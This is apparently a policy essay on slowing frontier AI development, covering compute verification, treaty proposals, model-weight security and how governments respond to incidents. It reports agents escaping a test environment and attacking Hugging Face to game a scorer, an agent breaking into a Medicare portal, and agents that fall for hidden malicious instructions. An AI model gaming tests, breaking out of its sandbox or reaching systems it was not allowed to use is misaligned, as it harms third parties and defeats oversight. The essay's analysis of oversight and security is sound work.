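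Random checks are better at catching big projects than small ones. If inspectors re-run 1% of all jobs, they have a 99% chance of sampling at least one job from a forbidden project made up of 500 jobs, but only about a 10% chance if the project needs ten. The checks cover only the computers inspectors know about, so IFP wants US intelligence agencies to track foreign AI chips much as they track material for nuclear weapons.

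None of these verification methods is mature, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI research to be fully automated by 2028, so the verification tools could easily arrive too late.

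IFP proposes a contest to speed up the work. Teams would receive small clusters of chips, sign mock agreements with one another, and win prizes for cheating without getting caught or for proving that another team had cheated. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, because a real agreement would give both sides strong reasons to look for them.

Until better verification tools exist, governments would have to rely on mass inspections or closing data centres. IFP warns that pacing could then become a euphemism for pausing. Inspectors with crude tools can confirm that a data centre has shut down, but would struggle to confirm that it was running only permitted research.

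### A verified deal to delay superintelligence

The most detailed plan for an agreement is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The project's announcement, *AI 2040* (2026), presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios in *First look* (2026) that the transition should take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

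Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the scenario, describes how the deal would work. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments could jointly control where new chips go. They would find existing chips by checking sales records and looking for data centres that use as much power as a city. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would find 98.5% of them. The chips would then move to licensed data centres that inspectors from the other country could enter. The monitoring equipment would take one or two more years to develop.

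Companies would keep training models under a shared ceiling on capabilities, which both countries would raise in equal steps at the same time. The countries would stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI systems were about as capable as the best human experts. Those systems would do alignment research inside sealed data centres, watched by people and by AI systems from other companies and countries. This resembles the pause before handoff in the AI Futures Project's alignment roadmap, except that the two governments would have several years for it, while a single cautious company has at most one.

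The plan has a deadline, based on the view that going too slowly is also dangerous. Arms treaties do not last forever. For example, Russia suspended its part in its last major nuclear treaty with the United States in 2023, amid tensions over Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. Better algorithms will also let people train dangerous models on less and less hardware, until there are too many computers to inspect.

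The hidden chips also set a deadline. The AI Futures Project estimates that if China concealed 1.5% of its chip stock, a secret project would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion. That estimate depends heavily on how fast the project's software improves. If its training efficiency kept doubling at today's rate, the hidden chips could do as much in a little over two years as China's whole stock can do with today's software. A small project with few chips for experiments would probably improve much more slowly, unless it could learn from research elsewhere. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that substantial uncertainty remains about covert projects and that the plan's team members had different intuitions.

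The review *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. Each country could destroy the other's AI chips, but would lose its own as a result, and the plan has no rule for who decides what either country may do with its chips. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning while they work. American regulators want to ban the technique and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until China gives in. One of the plan's authors replied that they left the structure loose on purpose and would welcome a better one, but think even this one would be better than no agreement.

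The reviewer's more damaging objection is to the threat itself. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch. The equivalent alarm for AI would be a panel of experts who disagree about whether a research result is dangerous. A country might also destroy the chips for an unrelated reason, such as its own economy relying on them less. Governments would be slow to sign anything that made this possible. China might also not want the deal, since it may not consider being eight months behind so serious. The plan's author accepts that this would weaken the argument, but adds that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to sign.

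Inspectors who can see what chips are doing might also be able to read what people say to AI systems. Plan A guarantees that no one will store users' conversations on up to 100,000 chips' worth of computing power worldwide, which is one millionth of the 100 billion chips' worth it would allow without that guarantee. The author says the plan would still work if the guarantee covered a much larger share. If so, nothing in the inspection scheme requires governments to include that protection, and a government that wanted to read everything could leave it out.

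### An off switch and a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to go further by building an off switch, the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. They would then use it to bring about an international halt.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty to halt development towards superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computation can be used to train any model, and would enforce the limit by tracking chips and checking their use. Better algorithms would undermine this limit, so the treaty would also ban research that moves towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. People could keep using today's AI. The halt would last until development could continue without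 the risk of catastrophe.

MIRI's Nate Soares thinks the employees' letter is much too mild. He compares AI to a bridge that some experts give a 2% to 20% chance of collapsing and others a 90% chance. Officials would close such a bridge at once, he argues, and nobody would write that it could improve commutes. He also thinks the security measures and oversight the signatories want to develop would be useless against a system that improves itself.

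Plan A and MIRI both warn that superintelligence could kill everyone, and both call for a deal with China. They differ on whether people can safely use AI systems about as capable as the best humans. If people can, pausing at that level would let those systems do an enormous amount of alignment research. If the systems could deceive or escape the people guarding them, stopping earlier is safer, though people would have to do more of the research themselves.

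Inspectors need less sophisticated tools to check a halt, at least in large data centres. A ban on research is much harder to enforce, because a few people with a small computer might be able to develop a promising idea. The halt also has to last. If an agreement had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 60% chance of surviving for ten years and an 8% chance of surviving for fifty. MIRI's plan therefore depends on either a treaty far more durable than most or a solution to alignment within a decade or two.

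### Slow down now, or only get ready?

The signatories of the employees' letter want a way to slow AI development in case it is needed later, and IFP does not think the evidence yet justifies slowing down. Paul Christiano thinks it probably does. He co-invented the method of training AI from human feedback, used to lead safety work at CAISI and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he speaks only for himself. In his November 2026 Hinton Lectures, he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could.

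His third lecture proposes measures to start immediately, from transparency and shared safety standards to international coordination. He thinks developers should probably slow down now and stay slow until they have the security, governance and risk management that would let them stop later, when stopping matters most.

The opposing argument is that a slowdown would be more useful later. Suppose a leading company can stop for only six months in total. If AI makes safety research 1.5 times as fast today, stopping now yields as much research as people would do in nine months without AI. If AI will make the research three times as fast in two years, stopping then yields eighteen months' worth. With these invented numbers, waiting is better only if there is more than a 50% chance that the company will still be able to stop then. Christiano's proposal would also increase that chance, since governments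 would use the earlier slowdown to develop the means to stop AI development later.

Amodei believes that current models offer almost endless insight into what can go wrong, and that an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. But he considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei means a pause by American companies alone, and wants him to say whether he would support one that included everybody.

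Slowing AI development also delays treatments that could save lives. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, postponing it by a year would lead to 30 million deaths. With about eight billion people alive, the delay would prevent as many deaths as it caused, on average, if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by about 0.4 percentage points. This estimate leaves out future generations, which would strengthen the case for delay, and the wars and pandemics that AI might prevent, which would weaken it.

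By that arithmetic, even a small reduction in the risk of extinction would justify a year's delay. Whether a delay would reduce the risk at all is harder to judge, and depends on whether people use the time well and whether rivals also slow down. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for speed is that the world will need powerful, aligned AI to defend against other people's systems. A slowdown that bound only the careful developers would make that defence harder.

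Pacing AI development would leave people with the models they already have. Rodriguez notes that even if companies built nothing more powerful, today's models could still transform science and medicine. IFP's proposal would move chips out of risky research and use some of them for this kind of work.

IFP also warns that after a serious accident, voters may demand action, and politicians without a plan might adopt a crude policy. New York has already paused permits for the largest new data centres, and several US senators have proposed national moratoria. A ban on data centres would slow both useful and dangerous AI, while companies could continue automating research on the chips they already own.

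### The talks between the United States and China

An international limit needs the support of the United States and China, whose governments both rejected the idea when Amodei raised it. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

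The US and Chinese governments have nevertheless started talking. In November 2024 they agreed that AI should not make decisions about nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they set up a dialogue on AI risks. The Korea Times reports that talks between the US Treasury and Chinese economic planners have concentrated on financial stability and misuse by criminals and other hostile groups, and suggests adding loss of control and recursive self-improvement. IFP wants the two sides to compare guidelines for automated AI research and discuss which verification tools each would accept. Neither step would require a promise to slow AI development.

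Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account said that AI should always remain under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* that neither government had put that agreement in a written statement. Neither has announced a limit on automated AI research or a way to verify one.

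## Security of models and of the companies that build them

A developer that slows down gains time only if nobody can steal its best model and continue the work. A thief would not be bound by the developer's promises, and could train away the model's refusals, run it without monitoring and use it to build a successor. Todd adds that if models are easy to steal, dangerous capabilities will spread before society can adapt. These are reasons to do security work first, even for people who think alignment matters more in the end.

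### How theft shortens a lead

Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival and stops to work on safety. The developer has six months if the rival has to catch up through its own research, but only one if the rival can copy the weights within a month. If AI makes safety research three times as fast, copying the weights cuts the safety work the developer can do before the rival catches up from eighteen months' worth at today's pace to three.

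A rival that stole a model's weights would still need chips to run it. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China. If the same ratio held between two companies, the thief could run only a tenth as many copies of a model that does AI research. Theft removes a lead in models but not in computing power, so weight security and chip controls reinforce each other.

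When rivals depend on copying the leader, the leader can also slow down without losing as much of its lead, because the rivals then have less to copy and slow down too. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that China's best models score about as well on dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier, although it estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power. Chinese companies manage this partly through ingenuity and partly by using American chips and training on the outputs of American models.

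If a leader stops when it is *G* months ahead, and the rival's own research moves at a fraction *s* of the leader's former pace, the rival catches up after

*G* / *s*

months. With a lead of six and a half months, that is six and a half months if the rival needs no help (*s* = 1) and 26 months if it would move at a quarter of the pace alone. The common warning that China would soon overtake a slower America assumes that *s* is close to 1.

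Nobody has measured *s*. IFP cites an American industry estimate that preventing Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models would add about seven months to the US lead, nearly doubling it. American companies have a commercial interest in a high estimate. The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Models Going Rogue Fuels Debate on Cybersecurity* reports that experts disagree about how much the Chinese company Moonshot AI relies on such training.

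The argument that the leader would lose little by slowing down also fails if the rival steals the leader's model weights just before the leader stops. *G* then falls almost to zero, and *s* rises if the stolen model can do AI research.

### What needs protection, and from whom

Model weights are the most obvious target. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) identified 38 ways to attack them, from simple trickery to a military takeover. It sorted attackers into five groups, from amateurs to the best-resourced states, and proposed a security level to stop each. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders, and level 5 the most capable states. An amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's software, while a top state would have more than an 80% chance.

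Research ideas are harder to guard than weights because they are spread across code, messages and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that someone can give an idea away in a short conversation. Their main recommendation is compartmentalisation, where each employee learns only what the job requires. To keep ideas from the most capable states, a company might need isolated buildings, intensive vetting and limits on remote work and travel. A stolen idea is less immediately useful than a stolen model because the thief still has to train a model.

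An attacker may also want to alter a model instead of stealing it, so the training process is worth guarding, including its data, code and chips. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden flaw in an American model to exploit in wartime. The flaw would not hurt the developer's profits in peacetime, so the developer has too little reason to pay for protection.

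The newest problem is the AI systems that do research inside the companies. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (October 2026), Sarma, Steratore and colleagues argue that these systems have insider-level access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models. Somebody who took control of one could subtly influence how the company builds its later systems. Sarma and colleagues add that no publicly known AI system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors, so these systems' access is currently greater than their authority.

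An agent doesn't have to be misaligned to do as much damage as a bribed employee, because it may follow malicious instructions hidden in a document. In Gray Swan's tests, models differed enormously in how well they resisted such instructions. A company can vet each employee separately, but copies of one model share the same weaknesses, so a trick that works on one agent will probably work on thousands.

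### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the most important week of the incident. They found that the agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages and that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Earlier accounts had put the number of attackers at one or two (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*).

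Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company detected and analysed it largely with its own AI. The agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no evidence that they had tampered with the models it offers to the public.

The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July, and on 20 July the company found that its own agents were responsible. It disclosed this publicly on 21 July. Activity leading up to the breach had begun in May, and OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted it to act sooner.

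METR and Redwood concluded that most of the agents' effort went into making cheating on a test look like honest work. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so ordinary reward hacking led to a security breach at another company. They concentrated on the hardest and perhaps impossible tasks. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% came from the hardest 22%.

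The incident is poor evidence about how often ordinary agents would do this, because these models had strong hacking skills and were taking a hacking test without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public products. It is much better evidence about monitoring, since a leading AI company failed for a week to notice hundreds of its own agents attacking another company. IFP reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have since disclosed similar but less complex incidents, and suggests testing such models in highly secure clusters.

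### How attack and defence are moving

So far, AI has sped up finding software flaws much more than fixing them, even though repairing software is as digital a task as attacking it.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that even quantum computers should be unable to forge. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years before Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000. The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Each bit of key strength doubles the work of breaking a key, so going from 128 bits to 64, for example, makes the job about 18 billion billion times easier. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026), HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody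 had deployed it, so the discovery did no harm.

Flaws in encryption that people already use are harder to deal with. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) reports that on 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced they had independently found weaknesses in cryptographic protocols, though they saw no immediate threat to the public. Both companies now aim to move their own systems to newer encryption by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI*. The move will not protect old messages, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) has warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later.

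Attacks rose sharply in late 2026. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about eight times the spring's daily rate. Many of the Japanese cases probably involved AI, but nobody knows how many. The British agency found the attacks faster and cheaper than before but not novel, and thought good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

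By mid-November, people had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, as Clubic reports in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. Attackers exploit a steady share of about 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws has probably doubled too. Repairs are far behind. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI marks 217 as fixed and lists 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Some of those repairs may just be late, but if under 5% of known flaws have a fix, finding more does little for defenders until they can fix them faster.

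### Ways to keep a lead

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below RAND's security level 3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The Financial Times relied on two unnamed people, but Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that its defences could not stop sophisticated insiders or government-backed hackers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Anthropic added that no leading developer had reached the level required.

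Outsiders have got in by simpler routes. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026 in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic began its limited release. Using a model is less serious than copying its weights, but Anthropic had withheld this model from the public.

Improving security slows AI companies down. According to Ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, an Anthropic spokesperson said that the company had delayed its next training run by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and restricted the use of its development computers. A company whose nearest rival is three months behind would lose about half its lead in a six-week delay. Nevo expects companies to underinvest in security for this reason unless their competitors have to make the same sacrifice.

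Nevo proposes that the US government develop the tools for level 5 now and keep them ready, so that companies have to pay the full cost only once a model is dangerous enough to need them. RAND estimates that a secure data centre for running models would cost $37 million to $50 million as a proof of concept and up to $345 million at enterprise scale. Full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft standard for defence against the most capable states, cites existing US rules for classified facilities and for equipment that leaks electromagnetic signals. A government could move a dangerous model into such a facility after training, but that would not help if somebody had already copied the model.

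Chips are easier to control than model files. According to IFP, the United States and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but the US has access to only about ten times as much. IFP attributes the difference to approved sales, smuggling, foreign factories that may supply Chinese front companies, and Chinese companies' use of American chips through cloud services abroad. Closing off these sources could raise the US advantage to well over a hundredfold, though IFP expects that to add only several months to the US lead.

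The government has since tightened the rules on cloud services. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026) describes a licence requirement for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely.

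China's factories cannot yet replace the chips that export controls block. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a leading model but could get only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. Critics object that export controls push China to build its own chip industry. That drawback is serious if the transition to advanced AI takes fifteen years but minor if it takes three.

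A rival can also copy a model without stealing it. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Companies can block accounts that send suspiciously many questions, but Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers also buy records of conversations held through legitimate accounts. IFP wants the government to assure American companies that they can share information about such copying without breaking competition law. It also argues that chip controls weaken distillation, because a developer with fewer chips has to train a smaller model, which learns less from a large one.

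All of these measures protect a short lead. IFP estimates that Chinese models and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are both about eight months behind. Most leading Chinese companies release their best models as open weights. Unless that changes, even excellent security at OpenAI will keep a dangerous capability from terrorists only for months. IFP thinks that, at best, policy could extend the lead over China to more than two years.

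### Deterrence by sabotage

A long lead could itself be dangerous. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, expect a state that falls far behind to attack the leader's AI projects. They argue that a country that builds superintelligence threatens its rivals whether it keeps control of the system or loses it. Rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project, and a country that expects sabotage has less reason to start. Hendrycks and his coauthors call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

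Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of responses that begins with spying and covert interference with training, and rises through open cyberattacks on data centres to physical strikes and wider conflict. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and rivals could still sabotage the site before it opened. To limit escalation, they want governments to make the ladder clear in advance, put data centres far from cities and allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a facility that only serves customers.

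Threats of this kind do not work on terrorists, so the nonproliferation part of the strategy tries to keep advanced chips and dangerous models from reaching them. Governments would track advanced chips as they track enriched uranium, and chips could report their location and disable themselves if smugglers moved them. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose an international ban on releasing the weights of models with an expert virologist's skills. The remaining part of the strategy is competitiveness, which includes making AI chips in the United States in case the country loses access to Taiwan's factories.

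The strategy conflicts with the plans for level 5 security. Hendrycks and colleagues consider protection against a superpower implausible, partly because more than a tenth of the researchers at most US AI companies are Chinese nationals and removing them would drive talent abroad. They would aim to stop terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that a sabotage regime needs security strong enough to stop thieves who do not work for a state, but weak enough for rival governments to see a project's progress and disrupt it. On paper, RAND's level 3 comes close to this, but it may soon be too weak to stop criminals, because better AI could give them skills that only states have today.

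Like the threats in Plan A, this deterrence needs a clear warning sign. That would be hard to get if an intelligence explosion came from better software on existing chips, because satellite images would show no new buildings. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that sabotage would probably only delay progress and could lead to military escalation. If AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattack, missiles would be the only threat left, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. Covert tampering could also leave a powerful model behaving in ways that its developers neither intended nor understand.

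The idea is most convincing as a prediction, because governments that fear for their survival will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. They therefore have good reason to agree on limits beforehand. The idea is less convincing as a safeguard in a year-long transition, because governments might not recognise the danger or prepare a response in time.

### Imperfect security, secrecy and resilience

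Even if no company can keep out a determined state, more spending on security is valuable when time is short because it can delay a theft. If the rival in the opening example needed four months to copy the weights instead of one, the developer could do a year's worth of safety research instead of three months' worth.

A more troubling objection is that measures against theft can also hide abuse inside the company, because compartmentalisation means that fewer employees see enough to recognise or report it. Todd warns that one or two companies could start an intelligence explosion in secret and get far ahead, and Chan and colleagues fear that people with secret access to the best systems could use them to manipulate important decision-makers. The public learned of the July incident because the agents attacked a company that noticed and spoke up. If they had done the same damage inside OpenAI's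 own network, outsiders might never have heard of it. Outside evaluators embedded in the companies could reduce this danger, but only if security rules give them enough access.

The encryption discoveries show how hard it is to balance secrecy against public oversight. OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government, limited internal access to the findings, and kept their methods and the dates of discovery from the public. This was probably right, because publishing the methods would have helped attackers. But secrecy also leaves a few people with knowledge any spy agency would prize, and the public cannot check how they use it. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptographic research. They appear to have continued, reasoning that stopping would not keep adversaries from making the same discoveries.

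Others would rather strengthen everyone's defences than restrict access to models. Hugging Face defended itself in July with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and soon afterwards joined Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia in asking policymakers not to restrict open-weight models. IFP argues that the government would not have needed to restrict the release of Claude Mythos if defenders could patch important systems quickly. In August, IFP expected Chinese organisations to be able to use an equally capable model by the end of 2026, which left about four months to prepare.

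Defences last longer than restrictions because they work no matter which model an attacker uses. But they take time to build, and restrictions can provide some of that time. IFP supports a project that would use AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of widely used code into a programming language that rules out whole classes of flaws. The project aims to secure the most important software libraries before 2030, which could be too late if companies fully automate AI research by 2028.

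## The readiness of governments and other institutions

Export controls, vaccine factories and limits on AI research all depend on the authorities responding in time. To respond to a new danger, an institution has to notice that something has changed, work out what it means, decide what to do and then do it. The delays add up, and speeding up one step helps little if most of the delay is in another. The institution also has to remain accountable, so that courts, legislators or voters can correct a bad decision.

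### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response day by day from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later released. The agent was an internal one that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from a national health institute, the agent tried a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run its own commands on the server, then read program files and retrieved non-public data.

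| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
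| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials find out | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |
| 10 November | The government announces plans for a new regulator | 144 |

News that an OpenAI agent had breached Australia's Medicare system took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office, and OpenAI did not tell anyone in government until 83 of those days had passed. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* that the government's own systems failed to detect the intrusion, and that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted investigators to find out why. OpenAI discovered the breach only because the Hugging Face incident had prompted it to search through billions of old test and training runs.

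OpenAI then waited about four weeks before sending a message to a generic inbox. Staff check that inbox only once a day, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. The prime minister's office would have known nine days sooner if officials had passed the message on instantly, and 29 days sooner if OpenAI had reported the breach as soon as it documented it.

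No Australian law required OpenAI to report the breach. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that reporting was voluntary and that they would welcome a legal duty. The government plans to introduce one in 2027. A legal duty does not guarantee prompt reporting, though. Services Australia already has to report its serious data breaches to the privacy regulator, but iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that auditors found it had reported 117 of 165 at least 50 days after learning of them.

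Holding anyone to account has also been slow. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the police had not opened a criminal investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government published 18 recommendations from its review but kept the full report secret. Albanese cited national security as the reason. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear before the parliamentary inquiry and sent his chief strategy officer, who apologised.

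The breach did little damage. The portal held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records. The slowest steps came before any official knew about the breach. Officials might well move faster in a visible emergency, but a more capable agent could be harder to detect.

### What happens when officials rehearse

War games test the later steps. RAND has run the largest series, Infinite Potential. Girven, one of its organisers, counts 52 two-hour sessions, nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of play, which implies about 13 players a session. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one scenario, in which players act as a committee of the US National Security Council and recommend a response to the crisis facing the president's advisers.

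*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten two-hour exercises that RAND ran with 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players' recommendations depended on their answers to a few basic questions, such as whether AI merely adds to existing biological threats or changes them completely, and whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Governments could investigate such questions before a crisis, when they have more time.

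*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks on a huge scale. The players had no agreed threshold for a national emergency, so they had trouble agreeing on whether they faced a crisis and spent time debating the situation instead of responding to it. They also had no independent way to assess the model, so they relied on its developer's account of the risks.

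The government in the exercise had funded FlowGPT's developer with public money, so acting against the developer meant admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. Australia faces a milder version of this conflict, because it is trying to attract data centres from OpenAI while investigating the company. In the second half of the exercise, a rival released an equally capable model with few safeguards and downloadable weights, so any influence the government had over FlowGPT's developer no longer helped.

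Other war games cover the race between companies and countries. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and technology companies over several simulated years of AI development. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) drew on facilitators' experience of 43 games. It found that races between teams tended to be destabilising, that cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and that teams often reached international agreements that proved fragile. The AI Futures Project ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of a rapid transition. Participants play governments, companies and the AI systems themselves, which lets the designers see how they might react to one another.

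None of these games can measure how likely an outcome is. The designers choose the crisis and decide what the technology can do, so 43 games with the same rules are not 43 independent pieces of evidence. Facilitators may also remember the dramatic games best. The RAND and European exercises begin after somebody has told the cabinet about the crisis, so they leave out the problem of getting word to leaders, which was central to the Medicare case. These exercises are most useful for finding gaps that officials can fix, such as the missing emergency threshold.

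### Radical optionality

Governments could fill many of these gaps before they agree on any limits for AI developers. Winter and Bullock call their version of this strategy "radical optionality". It assumes that AI could change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, and might do so within ten years, and that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them. It also assumes that a technology with such important military uses will need some government oversight, and that the institutions to provide it take years to build.

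If all this is true, governments should immediately take the steps that improve safety without slowing innovation much. Companies would report risks to the government, and employees could safely report any risks their companies left out. Agencies would share information with close allies and test models before release. Winter and Bullock also want legal definitions that regulators can update faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Taxpayers would pay for most of these measures.

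Staff are a large part of that cost. Bullock (2026) accepts that governments cannot match the pay that companies such as Meta have offered leading AI researchers, but thinks easier hiring rules would help. He cites the early successes of the UK AI Security Institute as evidence that governments can attract such people. The institute has ten times the funding of its US counterpart.

Australia's policy before the breach shows how this strategy differs from simply waiting. In December 2025, the government dropped its plans for mandatory safeguards on high-risk AI and set up an AI Safety Institute with A$30 million and no statutory powers, as IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reports. Winter and Bullock might have supported holding back the safeguards, but they would have wanted powers to gather information. A duty to report incidents promptly would have placed almost no burden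 on OpenAI and could have eliminated most of the 29 days between OpenAI's discovery and its email.

The main objection is that somebody still has to decide when to use the new powers. Bullock admits that people may disagree about when AI has become dangerous enough to regulate. Suppose, for illustration, that restricting a line of AI research costs $50 billion whether or not the research is dangerous, and prevents $1 trillion of harm if it is. Officials should then restrict it whenever the chance of danger is above 5%. Just above that threshold, almost 19 out of 20 restrictions would prove unnecessary. A politician who had already imposed several unnecessary restrictions would have trouble defending the next one.

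Winter and Bullock warn that if governments start building capacity only when the risks are unmistakable, it will probably be too late. But they want governments to use that capacity to regulate once the need becomes clear, and in a fast transition that could be too late as well.

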